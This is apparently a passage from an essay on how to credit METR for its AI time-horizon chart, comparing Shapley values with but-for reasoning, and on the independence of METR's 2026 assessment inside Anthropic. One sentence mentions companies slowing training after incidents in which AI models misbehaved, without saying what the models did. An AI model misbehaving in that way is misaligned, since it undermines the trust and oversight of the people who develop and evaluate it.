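A quicker way to get this result is to split the benefit by year. METR gets all of the first year's benefit because only it could supply that, and it shares the other two years' benefit equally with its rival because either could supply it. If two rivals could each have published after a year, METR gets 1 for the first year and a third of the remaining 2, or about 1.67 in total. With nine such rivals, it gets 1.2.

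METR's but-for credit stays at 1 however many such rivals there are, but its Shapley value falls with each one added. The Shapley value would rise from 1.67 to 2 if the two rivals merged into one organisation, even if everyone did the same work. This is awkward because nobody can say how many groups would have built a time horizon, or whether OpenAI's benchmark team and safety team count as one rival or two.

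### Should a rival get credit for doing nothing?

In the example, the Shapley value credits the rival with one unit because it could have produced the benefit alone, even though it never built the measure and might have spent the year on something else. That makes sense as a way to reward the ability to help, but much less sense as a record of who helped.

The problem gets worse when METR has partners. Suppose METR needs a donor to do the work, while the rival can fund its own. Averaged over the six orders in which the three parties can join, METR and the donor each get 5/6 of a unit and the rival gets 4/3. The rival did nothing, yet it gets more than either of the two that produced the measure, because it can work without a partner.

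If we leave out everyone who didn't take part, METR and its donor share all three units equally, at 1.5 each. That is a sensible division of the work, but it ignores what would have happened without them.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, defended Shapley values in *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals*, a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main complaint about but-for credit is that the credits given to each party needn't add up to the total benefit. Suppose METR has no rival, and METR and its donor need each other. Removing either one loses all three units of benefit, so each can claim but-for credit of 3, and together they claim twice the actual benefit. If both report these claims to the public, charity looks twice as effective as it is.

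The sum of but-for credit can also be too small. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently. If either alone would have been enough, calculus would still have been invented without the other, so neither gets but-for credit and the total is zero. Shapley values give each of them half the credit.

The Shapley value is also the only method that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal amounts, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's credit for two separate projects together is the sum of its credits for each. These conditions seem fair, but they don't rule out credit for the idle rival, which counts as adding something because it would have produced two units alone. Anyone who objects to that credit is objecting to counting imaginary contributions when assigning praise.

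Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty with shares of credit in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A hundred miners are trapped underground, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. If the four rescuers share the credit equally, joining them gives you 25 lives, which is more than ten. But only the hundred miners survive if you join, whereas all 110 people survive if you go elsewhere.

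Shapley values don't solve this. Any four of the five available people are enough to save the miners, so each of the five is credited with 20 lives, which is still more than ten. A defender can reply that the five should first agree on the plan that saves the most people, and only then divide the credit. That is good advice, but then something other than credit has to decide what each person does.

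Parfit's next case shows the opposite mistake. The hundred miners can be saved only if you and three others all help, but you could save fifty other people instead. Your equal share of the miners is still 25, so if you choose the larger number, you will save the fifty and the hundred will die. But-for reasoning gives the right answer in both cases because it is based on how many people survive after each choice.

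It has a flaw of its own, which Parfit also described. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither shot makes a difference by itself. Parfit argued that both acts can still be wrong, because together they cause a death. Two funders of METR could similarly end the series together. If either grant is enough to keep it going, each funder might withdraw because its own grant makes no difference given the other's, and the series would then stop.

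### Praise and the next grant

The Shapley value works fairly well for dividing praise among people who actually contributed. Ngo proposed a scale, donors paid, contractors spent hours on the tasks, and METR's staff designed and ran the measurements. Several of these contributions were necessary, so it would be unfair to give one party all the praise because the work would have failed without it. It would also be strange to take away two thirds of METR's praise because some other group might have done the same work a year later. That group could deserve praise for what it did instead, as Epoch AI does for its index.

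Scientists share credit with a team that comes second if it has done the work. Hill and Stein found that the losing paper in a race gets 21% fewer citations than the winner, which gives it 44% of the pair's total. Both teams had completed their structures before the first became public, so nobody had to guess what the losing team could have done.

Hill and Stein describe an argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David that a second team can't convincingly show it would have succeeded without the first team's paper. OpenAI has this problem with its 2026 chart, which came after METR's paper, even though OpenAI was already sorting results by human time before that paper.

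Reputation also distorts how credit is divided. A well-known laboratory that beat a relatively unknown one got 65% of the pair's citations, but an unknown laboratory that won got only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. METR is now much better known than the Cybench team, so public attention is likely to exaggerate the difference between their contributions.

But-for reasoning is the better method for deciding a funder's next grant, provided that it accounts for what everyone else would do. Suppose a grant would keep METR's series going for another year, and that year's work is worth one unit. Without the grant, there is a 40% chance that another funder pays for it. If nobody does, METR's staff spend the year on other work worth 0.3 units. The expected benefit without the grant is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58 units, so the grant adds 0.42. It adds somewhat more if the other funder would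 have taken the money from something useful, because that then keeps its funding.

The funder should compare the result with what the same money could do elsewhere, and talk to the other funder so they don't both withdraw. METR's credit for the 2025 chart matters to the next grant only as evidence of how good METR's future work will be and how hard it would be to replace.

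## What does the case imply about independent evaluators?

The time horizon is a risky example to generalise from, since people discuss it only because it succeeded. Donors must decide whether to support an evaluator before they know which of its projects anyone will use, so a fair estimate of what their support achieves would also count the projects nobody used.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten projects at $1 million each. One becomes famous and produces $15 million of benefit, three produce $1 million each, and six produce nothing. Someone who knows only the famous project sees a fifteenfold return, but the average return is 1.8 times the money spent. If two thirds of the famous project's benefit would have come without the evaluator, that project adds only $5 million and the average return falls to 0.8 times the money spent. These numbers are invented, and calculating real ones would require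 a full list of an evaluator's projects, including the failures, which are the hardest to find.

### Measures that fewer people took up

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, another measure with an easily understood unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the measure compares how much an AI agent and a human have to spend to achieve the same improvement. AI tends to be cheaper for small improvements and people for large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they cost the same.

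METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The apparent gains from two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise.

There is little sign so far that others have adopted the expenditure horizon. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts relied on other evidence, and METR's public report on Anthropic centres on a version of Epoch AI's index. Four months is too short to call the measure a failure, but a donor who had funded it instead of the time horizon would have achieved much less so far.

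METR's experiments on whether AI speeds up experienced programmers drew plenty of attention, but the follow-up was inconclusive. The first experiment found that tasks took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. In the follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR also warned that selective participation could have made both estimates of the speed-up too low. The Indian Express later reported that METR had found a speed-up of about 20%, which sounds more certain than METR was.

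Other groups' ideas did worse. Cotra's effective horizon length never became a practical measure, and nobody turned Cybench's solve times into a series before METR's chart appeared. People still mention these ideas partly because they resemble the time horizon. Failed evaluations that don't resemble a well-known one are harder to find.

Some successes are hard to find too. For its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, METR wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, one for each company, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. If a company fixed a problem because of its private report, outsiders might never hear about it. So judging evaluators by their public successes could also make them look less useful than they are.

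### Which work could someone else supply?

Some kinds of work that evaluators do are much easier to replace than others. Proposing a measure takes little effort, and Ngo had published the basic idea of measuring agents by task length before METR did. Analysis is also easy once the data are public. Fithian and Nguyen re-analysed METR's results without timing anyone themselves.

Human data cost much more, but a large company or government could pay for them if it had a reason to, as OpenAI did for GDPval.

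A series that covers several companies needs steady staff as well as money. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues had 11 contributors, including METR's chief executive. METR had only about 30 staff that spring. A new evaluator could test any model on sale, but it would have to spend years producing tasks and finding people to attempt them.

Examining a company from within also requires the company's permission, which a donor can't buy.

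### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its November 2025 progress report, METR said it planned to assess the risks of whole companies, not just single models. Its most detailed examination of one company took place at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the speedup came from AI, and whether anything was likely to limit it.

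Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training computation, headcount, the use of AI and benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

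On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and different methods gave different figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
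| Anthropic's models on its version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR said the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

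METR also warned that its estimate could be too high. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information.

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After seeing a private version of the report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development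 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Readers with only the public version would have found this understatement hard to establish.

In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on them, and publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Zvi notes that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

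Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding the most evidence when progress is fastest and the public has most reason to want to see it.

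### Is this work harder to replace?

Outsiders can't test a company's unreleased models, so they may miss part of its progress. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer unreleased models. Zvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump.

The work also takes experience. METR had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak survey of how staff used AI (METR, 2026). Few other groups would have known as well what to ask for in August.

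But outsiders could partly approximate METR's headline finding. In July, Kwa (2026) made an estimate that needed no permission from Anthropic. He started from a public statement that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good as before and used standard economic models to account for coding being only part of research. All of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and a researcher's output is not the same as the pace of a company's progress.

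Anthropic could also have invited another evaluator. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators, and says Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. These groups may not have been ready to do METR's assessment, but they had less need to prepare for it while METR was available.

Companies also decide how much each evaluator may publish. For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Anthropic has since given six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, which McCandlish describes as separate from the 11-week assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on risk but can require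 narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio has less access and needs approval to publish.

I think METR was harder to replace as an assessor at Anthropic than as the publisher of a chart, but Anthropic's consent was even harder to replace. The assessment needed both, so Anthropic deserves some of the credit for it, as well as the blame for what readers can't see.

A law could make independent evaluators less dependent on companies' consent. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that British MPs heard that evaluators lack guaranteed access. The MPs proposed a regulator that could require independent verification of companies' safety claims. If companies could not refuse such checks, the main shortage would be of people able to do them.

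Giving evaluators access doesn't solve the problem of checking their work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. This is her own opinion, not METR's, but METR acknowledges that its Anthropic assessment falls short of this standard. The time horizon measurements come much closer, since METR publishes the results of individual runs.

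### What METR's funding means for its independence

METR gets its money mainly from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project, The Indian Express reports. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. METR says on its website that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and that it uses the access and tokens companies provide for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

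No company can threaten METR by refusing to pay it. A company could withdraw its credits, but METR could still buy access to public models. Running each of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 eight times takes 1,824 runs. At an illustrative $20 of computing per run, testing one model would cost about $36,000, which a donor could cover.

Losing access to internal records would do more damage, because METR couldn't buy them anywhere else. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, but a team that uses Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal systems depends on Anthropic operationally for that work.

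Companies' help also makes evaluations look cheaper than they are. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about half a year of one person's work, which would cost roughly $160,000 at an assumed $300,000 a year, including overheads. That is less than the figure of about $250,000 for the timed human work behind the original chart. But the $160,000 excludes the free tokens and the time of Anthropic's staff, two of whom met METR's team frequently and collected and analysed data for it. An evaluator with the same budget and no cooperation would have learned much less.

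### Has a time horizon changed any decision?

People adopt a measure when they cite it or include it in their documents. It influences them only if they do something they wouldn't have done otherwise. Developers, forecasters and journalists have clearly adopted the time horizon, but there is much less evidence that it has influenced them.

A critic who built one of the tasks in METR's suite argues that the chart mainly gives AI safety researchers an intuitive sense of what models can do, which helps them plan their work or argue that a model is too weak to cause some harm. But the critic thinks the chart's best-known outside readers paid more attention to growth than to safety. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's doubling time and called long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on. The critic concludes that the chart has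 probably helped companies and investors more than the public, although governments may have learned from it too. The critic would prefer work that favours a particular way of developing AI, such as tests of how well people can monitor a model.

The critic also compares the chart to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would keep getting denser. Chipmakers came to treat that prediction as a schedule and invested to meet it. A commenter replied that METR published the chart after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it can't have affected the models that first established the trend. Later growth doesn't show an obvious effect either, since doubling times of about four months are close to the 143 days METR had already found for models from 2024. The chart could still have attracted money without visibly changing the trend.

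The Indian Express makes much bigger claims. It says companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to keep the chart rising, and that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market. But it doesn't name any executive or investor who made a specific decision because of a time horizon.

The clearest company decisions had causes other than METR's chart. Anthropic set its threshold of two to eight hours of human work before METR published the chart. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training in 2026, but Cotra links this to incidents in which AI models misbehaved.

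The nearest example of official action comes from the UK government. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. He read MPs parts of a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of acceleration. The passages quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* don't mention time horizons. Burnham was also dealing with a cyber attack on a government department, which he thought AI had made possible.

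It is hard to name any company, government or legal decision that demonstrably depended on a time-horizon measurement. This is only weak evidence that no such decision exists, because boards and ministers rarely publish all their reasons. METR works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so its measurements could reach officials without leaving a public record.

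METR's assessment of Anthropic had a small but more traceable effect within weeks. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that had called for new laws, wrote to Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne asked for the full METR report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction.

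The chart may have helped indirectly by making METR famous. KSL reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, singled out METR in September as an appropriate outside evaluator. But METR had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI for years, so he might well have chosen it without the chart.

### What can a funder infer?

The case shows that a small group of evaluators can produce a measure that a whole field uses, but not how often this happens or whether people made better decisions as a result.

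The best reason to fund evaluators is that their skills take years to develop and may be needed suddenly. By the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies had promised to work with outside evaluators, and British MPs wanted to make independent checks compulsory. METR was ready to examine Anthropic because donors had already supported years of less famous work. If they had waited for proof that its measurements changed decisions, there might have been no experienced team to send. Donors therefore funded a team as well as the chart, and the team may be the more valuable of the two.

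Much of the benefit of independent evaluators is still unproven, and it is at least plausible that METR's chart encouraged investment in more capable AI. Some of the evaluators' public measurements would have appeared anyway after a delay. They also need a company's consent to work inside it, while a regulator with legal powers would not.

More money may not help METR much either. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Another million dollars might produce little extra work, or draw a researcher away from something equally useful.

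I think this weakens the case for a larger METR more than it weakens the case for independent evaluation. A funder could train new evaluators, or help a second organisation learn to do METR's work inside companies, so that the work didn't depend on one team. It could also pay to time people on long tasks and publish the results. Before funding work inside a company, it could require that the company have no veto over the findings and that the evaluator be free to challenge redactions in public.

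A funder could also reduce the selection problem in its own records. Before each project starts, it could ask the evaluator to write down who might act differently because of the project and which results would persuade them. A few years later, it could check what those people did, including for forgotten projects.
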